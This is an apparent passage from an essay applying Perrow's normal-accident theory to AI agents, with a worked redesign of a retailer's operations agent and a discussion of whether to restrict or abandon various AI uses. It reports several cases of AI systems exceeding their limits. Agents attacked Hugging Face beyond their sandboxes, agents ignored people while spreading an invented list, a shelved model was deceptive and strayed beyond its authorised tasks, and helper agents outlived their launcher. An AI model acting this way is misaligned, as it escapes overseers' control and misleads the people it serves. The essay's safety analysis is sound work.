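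Another explanation is closer to Perrow's. Aegis may have automatically given the airliner a new track number and reassigned its old one to a Navy plane landing far away. Crew members who asked about the old number would then have received information about the wrong aircraft. Ding answers that developers should have foreseen the danger of changing track numbers automatically, or at least added an alert.

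Ding finds a similar mixture in the 2003 incidents in which Patriot air defences fired on or targeted friendly aircraft. Exercises had already shown that Patriot was poor at telling friend from foe, and nobody had fixed the problem. But in one of the three incidents, Patriot radars working close together produced false missile tracks, which Ding accepts is closer to an unforeseen interaction. Ding's third case is the 2017 collision between the destroyer *John S. McCain* and a tanker, which killed ten sailors. The Navy had replaced the ship's mechanical throttles with touch screens without consulting its own experts on how people use equipment.

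As a contrast, Ding describes software for planning flights during the 2021 evacuation of Kabul. The Air Force team that wrote it worked closely with users, and fixed it within 12 hours when it struggled with the number of flights. One 17-day operation is weak evidence that this approach prevents accidents. All four cases are American, and Ding acknowledges that conditions favouring all three explanations are often present in the same accident. He also thinks poor development can make a system complex and tightly coupled, so his explanation partly complements Perrow's.

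Anthropic's four intrusions fit Ding's account fairly well, because they followed a misunderstanding between the company that built the exercises and the company that ran them. The retailer also has little say in how its agent's model is trained. But AI developers change their products far more often than defence contractors do, and OpenAI withdrew its sycophantic GPT-4o update within days of users' complaints. None of Perrow's fourteen marks covers how well developers listen to users, so a rater should record this separately.

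### Rules for making a rating

Government auditors criticised the testing of Aegis in a report published three weeks after the *Vincennes* shootdown. They had finished their interviews by the end of March 1988, about three months before the shootdown, so knowledge of the accident could not have shaped what people told them. To guard against hindsight, raters should date their ratings, and at least one should work from a description of the product without knowing its accident record.

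At least three people should agree on the product's boundary, then rate every mark separately and write down their reasons before they compare answers. If they all ask the same AI model for help, they may all repeat its mistakes. For each mark, they should state in advance what evidence would change their minds. The table gives an example of part of such a record for the operations agent, with invented ratings.

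| Mark | Three ratings | Reasons | Evidence that would change the rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interconnected subsystems | High, high, medium | The agent changes both the website and the database; one rater counted only links that had already caused trouble | A year of outage records in which no fault passed between them |
| Indirect information | High, high, high | Engineers rely on the agent's summaries | Regular checks that find the summaries match the logs |
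| No delays | Medium, tight, medium | Engineers can pause the agent, but refunds go out every five minutes | A one-day hold on refunds |
| Substitutes only if designed in | Loose, medium, tight | The raters disagree about whether engineers could still do the work by hand | A drill in which engineers run the shop for a day without the agent |

The raters should report where they disagree instead of averaging their ratings. In this example, they agree fairly well about complexity but much less about coupling. They might place the agent well to the right on complexity and somewhere between the middle and the upper quarter on coupling. The drill would narrow the coupling range more than a fourth opinion would. The raters should not rank two products on an axis where their ranges overlap.

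An accident should change a rating only if it reveals something about how the system works. The Hugging Face case revealed that a package service connected sandboxes that OpenAI had meant to keep apart, which justifies a higher rating for interconnected subsystems. If an engineer traced a wrong refund to one mistyped price, the agent's complexity rating should not change, however much money the retailer lost, because the mistake would reveal no new connection.

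## Redesigning a deployment to be simpler and looser

A system that rates high on both axes does not have to be abandoned. In *Accidents, Normal*, Perrow gave three options for systems that could kill hundreds of people at once: abandon them, scale them back sharply, or redesign them so that their interactions are more linear and their coupling is looser. The retailer's operations agent can't cause that much harm, but the same kind of redesign would make it safer. It should also be easier to redesign than a power station because, as Maas observes, AI is arguably more flexible to configure.

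A change moves a system on the chart only if it alters at least one of Perrow's fourteen marks. Switching to a more accurate model usually alters none of them. The agent would make fewer mistakes, but each one could still spread through the shop in the same ways, and the engineers would have the same amount of time to respond.

### Air traffic control

Perrow's example of loosening is air traffic control, with its separation rules and narrow routes. US controllers who use radar keep aircraft three to five miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically, according to Flying's *Separation Standards*. This distance gives controllers time to notice a mistake and turn one of the aircraft away. For example, an aircraft flying 50 knots faster than the one ahead needs six minutes to close a gap of five nautical miles.

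The required gap between aircraft also grows with the danger. Large aircraft leave turbulence behind them, so the FAA's *Section 5. Radar Separation* requires a heavy aircraft to stay six miles behind one of the largest class in some conditions.

Other rules make the system simpler. Besides dividing the airspace into sectors, as Dulac and colleagues describe, the system's designers tightly limited how one controller hands an aircraft to the next. They also reserved parts of the airspace for different kinds of flying, such as by sight or by instruments. Controllers therefore have fewer unexpected encounters between aircraft to consider.

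More slack means fewer aircraft fit into the same airspace, so there is always a reason to reduce it. In 2015 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs US air traffic control, cut the minimum separation from five nautical miles to three in some airspace up to about 23,000 feet (AIN, *FAA Expands Use of 3-nm Separation at Mid-Altitudes*, 2015). The faster aircraft in the example would now close the gap in just over three and a half minutes. The FAA ran simulations and flight tests first, so the change may well have been safe, but it traded slack for capacity.

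### The flash crash of 2010

Financial markets are a closer comparison for AI agents, because programs do much of the trading. On May 6, 2010, US share prices collapsed and recovered within about 36 minutes. The staff of two US regulators investigated, and *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010) quotes their official report at length.

At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The value of an E-mini follows the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. The program was set to sell 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price, so it sold faster when other traders became more active. In 13 minutes it sold about 35,000 contracts and the price fell 5.1 percent. By 2:45:28, buy orders for fewer than 1,050 contracts remained, less than 1 percent of the number at the start of the day.

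At that moment an automatic rule at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused E-mini trading for five seconds. Prices stabilised when trading resumed at 2:45:33, and over the next 23 minutes the contract rose 6.4 percent. Much of that recovery came in the first three minutes, when the contract rose from 1056.75 to 1097, according to Duffy (2010), who testified to the Senate for the exchange's owner, CME Group. According to CME Group (2010), the pause worked because it let traders enter, change or cancel orders, which brought buyers back.

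CME Group had an interest in praising its own safeguard, and nobody can know how the price would have moved without it. The market also remained fragile. According to the trade association FIA, the gap between buying and selling prices soon returned to normal, but the number of waiting orders stayed much lower than before. Still, the regulators' timeline fits CME Group's explanation well, and Kirilenko and colleagues recommend wider use of short pauses, followed by a coordinated reopening.

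The pause covered only one market. Many individual shares kept falling after 2:45, and between 2:40 and 3:00 more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities were made at least 60 percent away from their 2:40 prices. Some shares had a slowdown rule on one exchange, but CME Group recounts that orders then went to other exchanges that had no such pause. A retailer could make the same mistake by delaying refunds in its order database but still letting its agent call the payment provider directly.

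The length of a pause must also suit whoever has to use it. Five seconds is a long time for a trading program but almost useless to an engineer who needs half an hour to respond to an alert. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that an official advisory committee thought five seconds might be too short even for markets if major news broke. The MWCB Working Group reviewed the market-wide halts of March 2020, which lasted 15 minutes each, and concluded that they appeared to have calmed trading without doing harm.

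### Whether safeguards make things worse

Perrow doubts safety devices mainly because each one is another part that can fail or interact with the rest. The misleading light at Three Mile Island and the loose zirconium sheet at Fermi were both added for safety. Maas makes the same argument about AI, warning that monitoring software, automatic fail-safes and tripwires can fail unnoticed or react in unexpected ways, and can make the source of a problem harder to find. They may also lead people to trust the system more and take greater risks with it.

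Dulac and colleagues find this argument convincing when applied to redundancy, meaning backup parts that do the same job. A Lockheed L-1011 flying out of Miami lost oil pressure in all three engines because mechanics had left the same seals off each. NASA's managers launched the Challenger shuttle in cold weather partly because they trusted a second seal to hold if the first failed.

But engineers have other ways to make a system safer, and Dulac and colleagues argue that Perrow overlooks them. A factory can replace a dangerous material with a harmless one. A manufacturer can shape plugs so that mismatched ones don't fit together. Designers can also remove unnecessary connections or add slack to the ones that remain. These changes often make a system simpler, and they work even if nobody has predicted every accident. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) draws lessons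 for AI from the same engineering tradition.

The reply is mostly right, though a little unfair to Perrow, who recommended simpler and looser designs himself. It also has a gap, because the alternatives that Dulac and colleagues list include monitoring and interlocks, which add parts too. For each measure, a designer therefore has to ask what happens if it stops working without anyone noticing. If a delay on refunds fails this way, the money goes out as fast as before the redesign. That is worse than having no delay if staff have stopped checking refunds because they believe they have a day to catch mistakes.

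### Six changes to the operations agent

The retailer can start with the changes that remove connections and make those that add parts later. The quantities below are invented. The shop takes 200 orders an hour and makes 600 refunds a day, 30 of them over $200.

The retailer replaces its one agent with two that have separate tools and permissions. A code agent edits the website and cannot see customers' messages or the live order database. An orders agent reads messages and orders but has no access to code, and it can change an order only through a form that limits a refund to the price paid. The split lowers proximity, because a customer's text no longer appears alongside the instructions for editing the website. It also lowers the rating for interconnected subsystems, because neither agent can change both the website and the database. With the form, no mistake by the agent can turn a $50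 order into a $5,000 refund.

The drawback is that an engineer has to handle any problem that involves both code and orders. Reid and colleagues warn that if companies restrict agents enough to satisfy an ordinary risk assessment, the agents may be suitable only for narrow, procedural work. The separation can also fail if an agent without permission asks an agent that has it to act, and the second agent obeys. Reid and colleagues call this a confused deputy and recommend rechecking authority at every sensitive action.

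The two new agents do not send each other messages. If the orders agent finds a fault in the website, it fills in a form with fixed fields, and an engineer decides whether to pass it on. This reduces feedback loops because neither agent reacts directly to the other's actions.

In an experiment called the AI Village, a shared file was enough to link agents. Four agents were organising an event there in 2025 when one of them, OpenAI's o3, invented a list of 93 contacts. Another agent looking for the list created an empty file with a suitable name, and every agent that later found the file treated it as proof that the list existed. They searched for four days, although people repeatedly told them there was no list. The agents ran on models from more than one company, but this variety did not stop the error from spreading. The retailer therefore has to separate the two agents' files and memory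 as well as their messages. Its form will also slow down simple questions and may have no field for an important detail.

**A delay before irreversible actions.** Refunds now wait 24 hours before the payment provider sends them. This changes the rating for delays and adds slack. An engineer needs 30 minutes to stop a wrong refund, which used to be six times the time available and is now 2 percent of it. At night, the response takes three hours, or 13 percent of the time available.

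The delay makes every honest customer wait a day. It only helps if someone reviews the refunds during that time, because customers who receive too much money seldom complain. Staff will also want to waive the delay for angry customers, and routine waivers would restore the five-minute route.

**Human confirmation.** An employee must approve each refund over $200 during the waiting period. Bianchi and colleagues similarly suggested that cars that take spoken commands show a screen asking the user to confirm an operation, which they noted would reduce coupling. Such a buffer has to be designed in. At two minutes each, 30 approvals take an hour a day. Approving all 600 refunds would take 20 hours, and tired staff would soon approve them without checking.

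Reid and colleagues propose capping each reviewer's workload and slowing the agents when the queue exceeds the cap. They also suggest planting known errors among the requests to measure how many the reviewers catch. Maas worries that a person who nominally approves everything may be there mainly to take the blame. A reviewer who can only approve or reject individual refunds fits that description, so the retailer should also let reviewers stop the agent.

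**Staged release.** New code used to wait an hour on a test copy and then reach every visitor. It now goes to 5 percent of visitors for two hours before reaching the rest, which adds slack and another designed buffer. About 20 orders pass through the new code in those two hours, compared with 400 under a full release.

A small trial can easily miss a rare fault. If the code spoils one order in 500, there is a 96 percent chance that all 20 orders in the trial go through correctly. Two versions of the website are also live at once, and the database has to work with both, so the sequence in which engineers make changes matters more than before. At night the engineer would take three hours to respond, and by then the code would just be reaching everyone, so the retailer starts releases only between 9 a.m. and 2 p.m.

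The retailer keeps a second model, from another provider, to replace the first during outages. Once a month an engineer replays saved tasks on the second model and corrects the instructions where its results differ. Easier substitution makes the deployment both simpler and more loosely coupled. The arrangement requires a second contract and a day of work a month, and the test goes out of date whenever either model or the instructions change. The second model may share some of the first one's errors, so the retailer does not treat agreement between them as proof that a change is correct.

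### Who can stop the agent

Any redesign also has to settle who may act when something goes wrong. Perrow's dilemma is that tight coupling calls for central control while complexity calls for local discretion, and one organisation can hardly have both. Local judgment can matter a great deal. At Three Mile Island, someone who had just arrived, about two hours into the accident, had the insight that kept the rest of the core from melting.

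Perrow found that risky systems usually erred toward central control, which designers and managers tend to prefer. He saw no clear solution except a massive redesign, which would make the systems less efficient.

High reliability researchers answered with the example of aircraft carriers, which have a strict chain of command but let even the lowest-ranking sailor abort a landing. Dulac and colleagues point out that the sailor can stop a landing but cannot order one. Giving people wider freedom to decide locally can be dangerous when their decisions affect each other. Before the Zeebrugge ferry accident, the people responsible for the ship's design, the harbour, the cargo and the timetable each made decisions without knowing how those decisions would combine.

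For the retailer, the roles are spread over several companies:

| Who | What they are well placed to notice | What they can stop |
|---|---|---|
| The model's provider | The same fault at many customers | The model, for all its customers |
| The retailer's engineers | Problems in the website, the database and the logs | Either agent, a release or a permission |
| Customer-service staff | One customer's strange refund | Nothing, unless the retailer gives them the power |
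| The payment provider | An unusual pattern of payments | Payments |
| The orders agent | An odd order, before any person sees it | Its own task |

The provider has the widest view of the model but knows almost nothing about the shop. If it replaces the model to fix a fault elsewhere, it may cause one in the shop. The retailer knows the shop but can't correct the model.

The agent is closest to the work, so it has the position that Perrow gave to operators. Maas sees a conflict between automating a task for speed and leaving people enough freedom to respond flexibly to errors. The carrier rule partly resolves this conflict. The agents, the customer-service staff and the engineers can all stop refunds or a release, but only a named engineer can restart them. This causes some unnecessary stops. Reid and colleagues warn that helper agents can keep running after the agent that launched them has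 shut down, so a stop also has to reach everything the agent has started.

A stop button at the retailer can't stop systems run by the other companies. The retailer therefore needs to agree in advance on a named contact at the model's provider and another at the payment provider. Otherwise a warning may sit unread, as OpenAI's email about the Medicare breach did for almost 36 hours.

Looser coupling also makes the dilemma less severe. With a day before the money leaves, the engineer can stop the refunds, ask the clerk who noticed the problem what looked wrong, and wait for the provider to answer.

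### The new ratings and the lost speed

The redesign changes eight of the fourteen ratings, assuming that all six measures work as planned.

| Mark | Before | After | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proximity | High | Medium | Only the orders agent reads customers' text |
| Interconnected subsystems | High | Medium | The website and database still depend on each other, but no agent changes both |
| Limited substitutions | Medium | Low | A second model has passed the same tasks |
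| Feedback loops | High | Medium | Each agent still reacts to its own results, but not to the other's |
| No delays | Medium | Loose | Refunds can wait a day, although the shop keeps taking orders |
| Little slack | Tight | Medium | Staff have time to read the riskiest changes |
| Buffers only if designed in | Tight | Medium | The buffers are still designed, but a day's wait also gives people a chance to notice what no check covers |
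| Substitutes only if designed in | Medium | Loose | The second model or the engineers can take over |

Rated together, the agents end up right of centre on complexity and somewhat below the middle on coupling. The redesign has reduced their coupling more than their complexity. Both agents still run on the same model, which nobody fully understands, and engineers still learn much of what happens from summaries. The rating for multiple interacting controls stays high, and if anything the new delays, approvals and release stages raise it, so this part of Perrow's objection to safeguards still holds.

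The shop is also much slower:

| Task | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Refund of up to $200 | Within 5 minutes | 24 hours |
| Refund over $200 | Within 5 minutes | 24 hours, if an employee approves it in time |
| Code change ready between 9 a.m. and 2 p.m. | 1 hour | 3 hours |
| Code change ready just after 2 p.m. | 1 hour | 22 hours, including the wait until morning |
| Fault that involves both code and orders | About an hour | About a day, because an engineer has to divide the work |

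Customers will notice the delay to refunds most. If the retailer decides a day is too long, it could hold small refunds for only four hours, just as the controllers match the gap to the danger. Responding to a fault at night would then take three of those four hours, and the most dangerous remaining fault would be one that produces thousands of small refunds.

After a year without an accident, a manager may want to shorten the delays further, as the FAA shortened the distances between aircraft. This can be reasonable if someone first measures how long staff take to catch an error, and rates the system again after the change. This kind of redesign is less useful for an agent that trades shares or defends a network against attack, because most of the agent's value lies in acting before a person could.

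## Whether to abandon, restrict or tolerate

Engineers can't loosen the coupling in some systems without defeating their purpose, and some systems stay dangerous after every affordable change. Someone then has to decide whether to tolerate such a system, restrict its use or abandon it.

Perrow was willing to keep some technologies in the complex, tightly coupled corner of his chart, including chemical plants, which share that corner with nuclear plants. The Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) applies Perrow's term "normal accident" to the Hugging Face break-in, but even if the label were right, it would not follow that anyone should abandon AI agents. That decision depends on how much harm their accidents could do and on what people could use instead, which are the two axes of a second chart Perrow drew.

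### Perrow's second chart

According to Piccard's review, the horizontal axis is net catastrophic potential, which combines the possible harm from system accidents and component failure accidents. The vertical axis is the cost of alternatives. Curves divide the chart into three regions.

| Group | Where it is on the chart | Perrow's examples |
|---|---|---|
| Abandon | High catastrophic potential and cheap alternatives | Nuclear power, nuclear weapons |
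| Restrict | Somewhat less potential, or more expensive alternatives | Some marine transport, DNA research |
| Tolerate and improve | Low potential, expensive alternatives, or both | Chemical plants, air traffic control, mining, road traffic |

Complexity and coupling account for only part of a system's position on the horizontal axis. Perrow rated shipping as more linear than complex, for instance, but still wanted to restrict some of it, because a cargo of toxic or explosive chemicals can do great harm in a port. Component failures count too, so although he classed neither Chernobyl nor Fukushima as a normal accident, both are evidence of the harm nuclear power can do.

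To judge catastrophic potential, Perrow sorted victims into operators, users such as passengers, bystanders, and future generations. He left operators out of the estimate and counted more than 100 passenger deaths as a catastrophe. He was most concerned about bystanders and future generations, who are usually more numerous, receive less compensation and know less about the risks.

These estimates can be badly wrong, even for a mature industry. Perrow expected accidents at chemical plants to kill hundreds of bystanders rather than thousands, according to a 1985 review of *Normal Accidents* in the *Columbia Journal of Environmental Law*. About half a year after the book came out, the leak at Bhopal killed thousands.

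He was no more exact about costs, and called his own balancing "impressionistic". He expected that giving up nuclear power would seriously disrupt the economy, but thought this might be better than contaminating a populated area. The 1985 review finds his economics vague and objects that he gave little attention to ordinary pollution. This matters because one of his alternatives to nuclear power was safe coal plants, and burning coal can harm people even without an accident. An analyst who compares an AI agent with human engineers should likewise count the engineers' mistakes.

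Before he recommended abandoning a system, Perrow also considered whether engineers could redesign it. In *Getting to Catastrophe*, he recommended abandoning existing nuclear plants because nobody could divide them into modules or decentralise them.

### Five uses of AI

AI has no single position on this chart either, so the table places five uses separately. These placements are judgments, as Perrow's were. Harm here means the harm AI could add compared with the alternative, since power grids and armies have accidents without it.

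| Use | Worst plausible harm | Alternative | Cost of the alternative | Group | Disputed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting text | The same costly mistake in many letters | People write for themselves | Small for one letter, large across an economy | Tolerate and improve | Hardly |
| Operating a firm's live systems | The firm fails, and customers lose money or data | Engineers approve risky changes first | Moderate, mostly in lost speed | Tolerate and improve | Partly, over large groups of agents |
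| Running critical infrastructure | A long blackout that kills hundreds or thousands | Operators and conventional automation, with AI as an adviser | Low at present | Restrict | Partly, over how much AI may do alone |
| Military command | Nuclear war | Officers decide, using separate sources of warning | Low for nuclear launch, uncertain for fast conventional defence | Abandon for nuclear launch, restrict elsewhere | Yes, outside nuclear launch |
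| Training more capable models with AI doing much of the research | Anything from serious security breaches to human extinction | Slower research led by people, or the models that already exist | From modest to enormous | Restrict, provisionally | Heavily |

**Drafting text** is the easiest use to place. A fault in a shared model could put the same wrong sentence in many letters, but firms can correct letters and refund money. This placement covers only accidents, because Perrow's charts don't cover deliberate misuse. A model that is safe enough for drafting letters can still need protection against people who ask it for help with a weapon. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, lists bioweapons made by individuals among the dangers of AI, according to Semafor's *Anthropic CEO Amodei warns of AI's fast-coming changes*.

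The retailer's **operations agent** also belongs in the group to tolerate and improve. At worst it could ruin the shop and lose its customers' money, which is far less harm than Perrow's threshold of 100 deaths. The retailer can reduce that risk by redesigning the agent, though this would slow refunds and releases.

Some firms' live systems can do more harm. Medsker and Virmani warn that people can't simply take back wrong outputs from agents that already advise patients and produce legal documents. An agent that changes drug doses in a large hospital could harm many patients before anyone noticed a pattern. It should probably have the same restrictions as an agent that runs infrastructure.

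**Critical infrastructure** has more catastrophic potential because people depend on it to stay alive. The Texas health department counted 246 deaths from the state's February 2021 winter storm and blackouts, which did not involve AI. Perrow rated power grids as tightly coupled but fairly linear. An agent that could read any message and operate any switch would make a grid more complex without giving its operators more time to respond.

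Grids already run without unsupervised AI agents, so an alternative is readily available. A strict reading of the chart would therefore put unsupervised control of a grid in the group to abandon. But AI can still forecast demand and suggest repairs while operators make the decisions, so AI use in grids as a whole belongs in the restricted group. The placement could change if grids became too complicated for people to run, since the alternative would then be less practical.

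Reporting rules are a mild form of restriction. In *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* (2026), Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz describe European guidelines that were due to take effect in August 2026. The guidelines would require companies that provide or deploy AI in high-risk settings, such as critical infrastructure, to report serious incidents. These reports could improve estimates of catastrophic potential, which are now mostly guesswork.

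**Military command** includes the clearest case for abandonment, AI with authority to launch nuclear weapons. The existing alternative can also fail. In June 1980, American command posts received a false warning of Soviet missiles, and bomber crews started their engines. Perrow's *Normal Accidents* attributes the warning to a faulty chip worth 46 cents. A device at the warning centre constantly sent test messages in the same format as a real warning, with the number of missiles set to zero, and the chip changed some of the zeros to twos. The centre had no monitors that showed what the device was sending.

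Officers knew the alarm was false because neither the satellites nor the radar had detected a launch. When the same alarm recurred three days later, they dismissed it in less than three minutes. An AI system that merged all the sensors into a single assessment could deprive officers of that independent evidence, and one that could launch by itself might not leave them enough time to dismiss a false alarm.

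Redesign can't help much with nuclear weapon control systems. Borrie (2014), in *A Limit to Safety*, argues that they have to be complex and tightly coupled for deterrence to work, and that significant risk is endemic in such systems. Countries with missiles on submarines can wait for people to decide how to respond to a surprise attack, because some of those missiles would survive it. This counters an argument that supporters of automation could make, that such an attack may leave no time for a human decision. Perrow wanted to abandon nuclear weapons, so he is very unlikely to have wanted to automate them.

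Other military uses are harder to place. A defence against a swarm of drones may have to act faster than any officer can, so relying on people instead of AI could lead to serious losses. Outside experts may also struggle to check the risk. Csernatoni (2026) writes in *Humanity's Promethean Gap with AI* that frontier systems are starting to test the limits of human oversight, while their developers still have considerable power to define the risks and the terms of scrutiny.

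**Training more capable models** is the most disputed entry, because people disagree about both axes. A research company is loosely coupled in many ways, as OpenAI showed when it paused some training for two weeks. But if training produced a system people could not control, the catastrophe could happen outside the company, where a pause would no longer help. As AI does more of the research, people could also have less time to notice they were approaching that point.

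### Proposals from liability to a halt

In 2023, Bianchi and colleagues wrote that "Abandoning AI is not an option", because hopes for a better future usually depend on better AI. They also considered AI too entangled with future economic development for anyone to stop it. Their summary reduced Perrow's three groups to two, technologies to abandon and technologies to redesign. Leaving out the restricted group makes limiting AI seem more drastic than it needs to be, because the only way left to limit its use is to abandon it. Society could, for example, keep AI out of nuclear launch decisions and still use it as a drafting assistant.

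Kapoor and Narayanan also want AI development to continue, but they think the law should make AI companies liable for what their agents do. They want more research on controlling agents, tools that put known methods into practice, and standards for how companies govern themselves. They reject the assumption that rogue agents are inherently catastrophic, and would instead build defences against specific risks such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and military AI.

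Liability gives a company a reason to take precautions that are hard to specify in law. It works less well for catastrophes, since a company can't pay out more than it owns. Insurance does not necessarily fix this. In *Accidents, Normal*, Perrow describes a large reinsurance company that found it could make more money by moving premiums between currencies than by preventing losses. It hired more traders, cut its property inspectors and accepted riskier properties. The trading profits more than covered the extra claims, but the public suffered more fires and explosions.

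Fear of liability can also discourage people from reporting near misses. In 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain in Virginia, partly because of a confusing map. United Airlines had already warned its pilots of the hazard through an internal reporting programme, but TWA had none. The US then set up a national reporting system that granted immunity, except in extreme cases, to people who reported mistakes. When Perrow wrote, it was receiving more than 4,000 reports a year, and he wanted similar systems for nuclear power and shipping. A liability law for AI could include the same kind of protection for companies that promptly report near misses.

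Davenport (2026), in *It's the Agents, Stupid!*, would go further and outlaw large swarms of agents. He doesn't oppose agents in general, and co-wrote a book about them, but he thinks they need human supervision, which he believes is possible only with a small group, perhaps fewer than ten. Google DeepMind researchers whom he cites consider ease of monitoring the most important condition for governing swarms, but they expect other agents, rather than people, to do the monitoring. There is some support for Davenport's preference for human monitors, since one of Anthropic's monitors accepted the same false belief as the model it was checking.

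The number of agents is a crude measure of danger. Davenport's rule would allow the retailer's two agents even if they could issue thousands of wrong refunds, but would ban 10,000 agents working on a proof without any network connection. But an inspector can count agents more easily than check that they are isolated, and a developer can be wrong about isolation, as OpenAI was about the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

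Amodei also favours restriction. Kapoor and Narayanan describe his 2026 call to "pace the frontier" as reflecting a concern that safety efforts are not keeping up with AI's capabilities. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei contrasts the speed of AI with that of politics. Four years before he wrote the essay, models could hardly write one sensible line of code, and now they write most of the code at the leading AI companies. He compares political institutions to Treebeard, the tree-like character in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. In terms of coupling, he is complaining that the time available to respond is shrinking while institutions respond no faster, and pacing would lengthen the time available.

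The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, calls for a ban on developing AI that would outperform people at nearly every mental task. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that developers could build such AI safely and the public strongly supported building it. This is conditional abandonment of one kind of AI, and it would not apply to the drafting assistant or the operations agent.

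Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make the most pessimistic case in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that developers can't reliably choose their models' goals, because they grow models through training instead of designing them piece by piece. In their view, a superhuman system with even slightly wrong goals would compete with people for resources and win. Engineers normally learn from failures, but the first serious failure of such a system would kill everyone. They therefore want an international ban, with monitoring of the advanced chips that training needs.

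Perrow's closing message about some systems in *Normal Accidents* was "abandon this, it is beyond your capabilities", which is close to what Yudkowsky and Soares believe about superhuman AI. Kapoor and Narayanan doubt that the danger will arrive without warning. They point out that rogue agents became widely known while still far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding their tracks. This is good evidence that people can detect today's agents, but weaker evidence that they could detect more capable ones, which may be better at hiding.

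A company can also abandon a single model. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October, because it fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, according to Reuters's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026). The *Wall Street Journal* had reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks. A later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November, according to the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (November 2026).

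On Perrow's chart, GPT-6.1 Astra had a cheap alternative, because OpenAI could keep selling its existing models while it worked on the next one. The decision to give up Astra shows that a leading company will sometimes sacrifice a product for safety. It is much weaker evidence about whether the company would give up a whole line of research, because that would cost far more and no successor would follow a few weeks later.

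### Whether competition makes abandonment impossible

The usual objection to any halt, that a rival would carry on, has little force for several of the five uses. If an electricity company refuses to let AI operate its switches, no foreign competitor takes over the grid. A retailer that delays refunds may lose some customers, but other retailers face the same risk of wrong payments, and a law could require the same delay from all of them.

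Perrow considered a commercial version of the objection in the 1980s, when American biotechnology investors could argue that strict safety rules would help Japan win the race in genetic engineering. He replied that the public would get the same benefits whether it bought the products from Japanese or American firms. American firms might lose money, but he thought the lower risk of a catastrophe would outweigh the loss.

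This reply works fairly well for consumer products but badly for weapons, since a country can't buy security from the country that threatens it. Amodei is concerned with competition over weapons. According to Semafor, he thinks democracies must move fast enough to outpace autocracies but carefully enough to avoid catastrophe, and he supports controls on exporting chips to China. Export controls might allow more time for caution by slowing China, though they could also make it less willing to sign an agreement.

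How much competition matters depends on which catastrophe people fear. If the danger is that an autocracy will use powerful AI for repression, staying ahead may help. If the danger is that nobody can control the AI, the winner of the race suffers along with everyone else. One country's halt then achieves little if others continue, but that is a reason to seek an international agreement, not to race. People who fear both dangers, as Amodei does, have to accept more of one risk to reduce the other.

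Scientists have restricted research in a competitive field before. In the early 1970s, the biologist Robert Pollack warned his colleague Paul Berg that an organism with spliced genes might infect people. In 1974, a group of leading researchers asked their colleagues to postpone certain experiments. In February 1975, scientists at an international conference at Asilomar, California, agreed on safety rules under which most of the work could resume. However, the field was small, with few commercial products at stake. AI companies have billions of dollars at stake, so it would probably take a law or treaty to make them hold back for as long.

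### Counting the benefits

On Perrow's chart, the cost of alternatives already includes a system's benefits, because people who give up the system lose whatever the alternative can't provide. Supporters of AI often present its benefits as a separate reason not to abandon it, but adding them to that cost counts them twice.

Only the difference between the system and its alternative counts. Critics of drafting assistants have to count the millions of working hours that typing every letter by hand would take. Supporters of training more capable models can count new discoveries that existing models could not make, but not the work those models would keep doing during a halt. In an example from Davenport's own essay, OpenAI used roughly 10,000 agents to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, although it couldn't rule out that the agents had benefited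 from the data of a researcher who was close to a solution. A limit of ten agents might have delayed or prevented that result.

A pause also sacrifices fewer benefits than a permanent ban, because it postpones most of them instead of cancelling them. The loss depends on how long the pause lasts. A treatment that arrives two years late, for example, can't help a patient who will die next year.

Perrow would also have asked who gets the benefits and who bears the risk. He distinguished risks that people accept for their own pleasure, such as skiing, from risks that firms impose on others for profit. Someone who lives downwind of a chemical plant has no say in how it runs. Training a very capable model is closer to running a chemical plant than to skiing, because a serious accident could affect people who never chose to use AI.

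Perrow tolerated systems if their risks were low or if the alternatives cost enough, so large enough benefits could keep a technology in that group however catastrophic its accidents might be. This makes some sense for a chemical plant, because most of the world would survive the worst accident and still need chemicals, but it makes no sense for a technology whose accidents might kill everyone, because nobody would be left to enjoy the benefits.

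### When the catastrophe itself is in dispute

Perrow recommended judging a technology by its potential consequences instead of its record. For nuclear power, that meant looking beyond the deaths so far to a rare disaster that could destroy whole communities and contaminate land for generations. The lack of a catastrophe from AI would therefore not have reassured him. But his approach gives no way to tell a potential catastrophe from an imaginary one. Physicists can at least calculate how much radioactive material a reactor contains, while no one has a comparable measurement for a superhuman AI.

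Perrow put some trust in the public's judgment. In a study Piccard describes, experts and members of the public rated 30 activities. They largely agreed on which ones were catastrophic, controllable or familiar, but disagreed on which were the riskiest overall. Experts seemed to judge risk by the number of deaths, while the public gave more weight to uncertainty, catastrophe and future generations, which Perrow thought was reasonable. The Statement on Superintelligence reflects a similar view, because it would require public support as well as scientific agreement.

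But public fear is a poor measure of catastrophic potential. Perrow argued that society should avoid a technology that raises even mistaken fears, because the fears are real. Taken literally, this would mean abandoning a vaccine if a false rumour made people afraid of it. Public opinion is better evidence of which risks people will accept than of how large those risks are.

A break-even calculation can show how much of the dispute matters. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a one-year pause in training would delay medical advances and cost 500,000 lives, while an AI catastrophe would kill all eight billion people. On average, the pause would save more lives than it cost if it reduced the chance of the catastrophe by more than

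500,000 / 8,000,000,000 = 0.00625 percent,

or one in 16,000. If a pause lowered the chance from 10 percent to 9 percent, the reduction would be 160 times the threshold.

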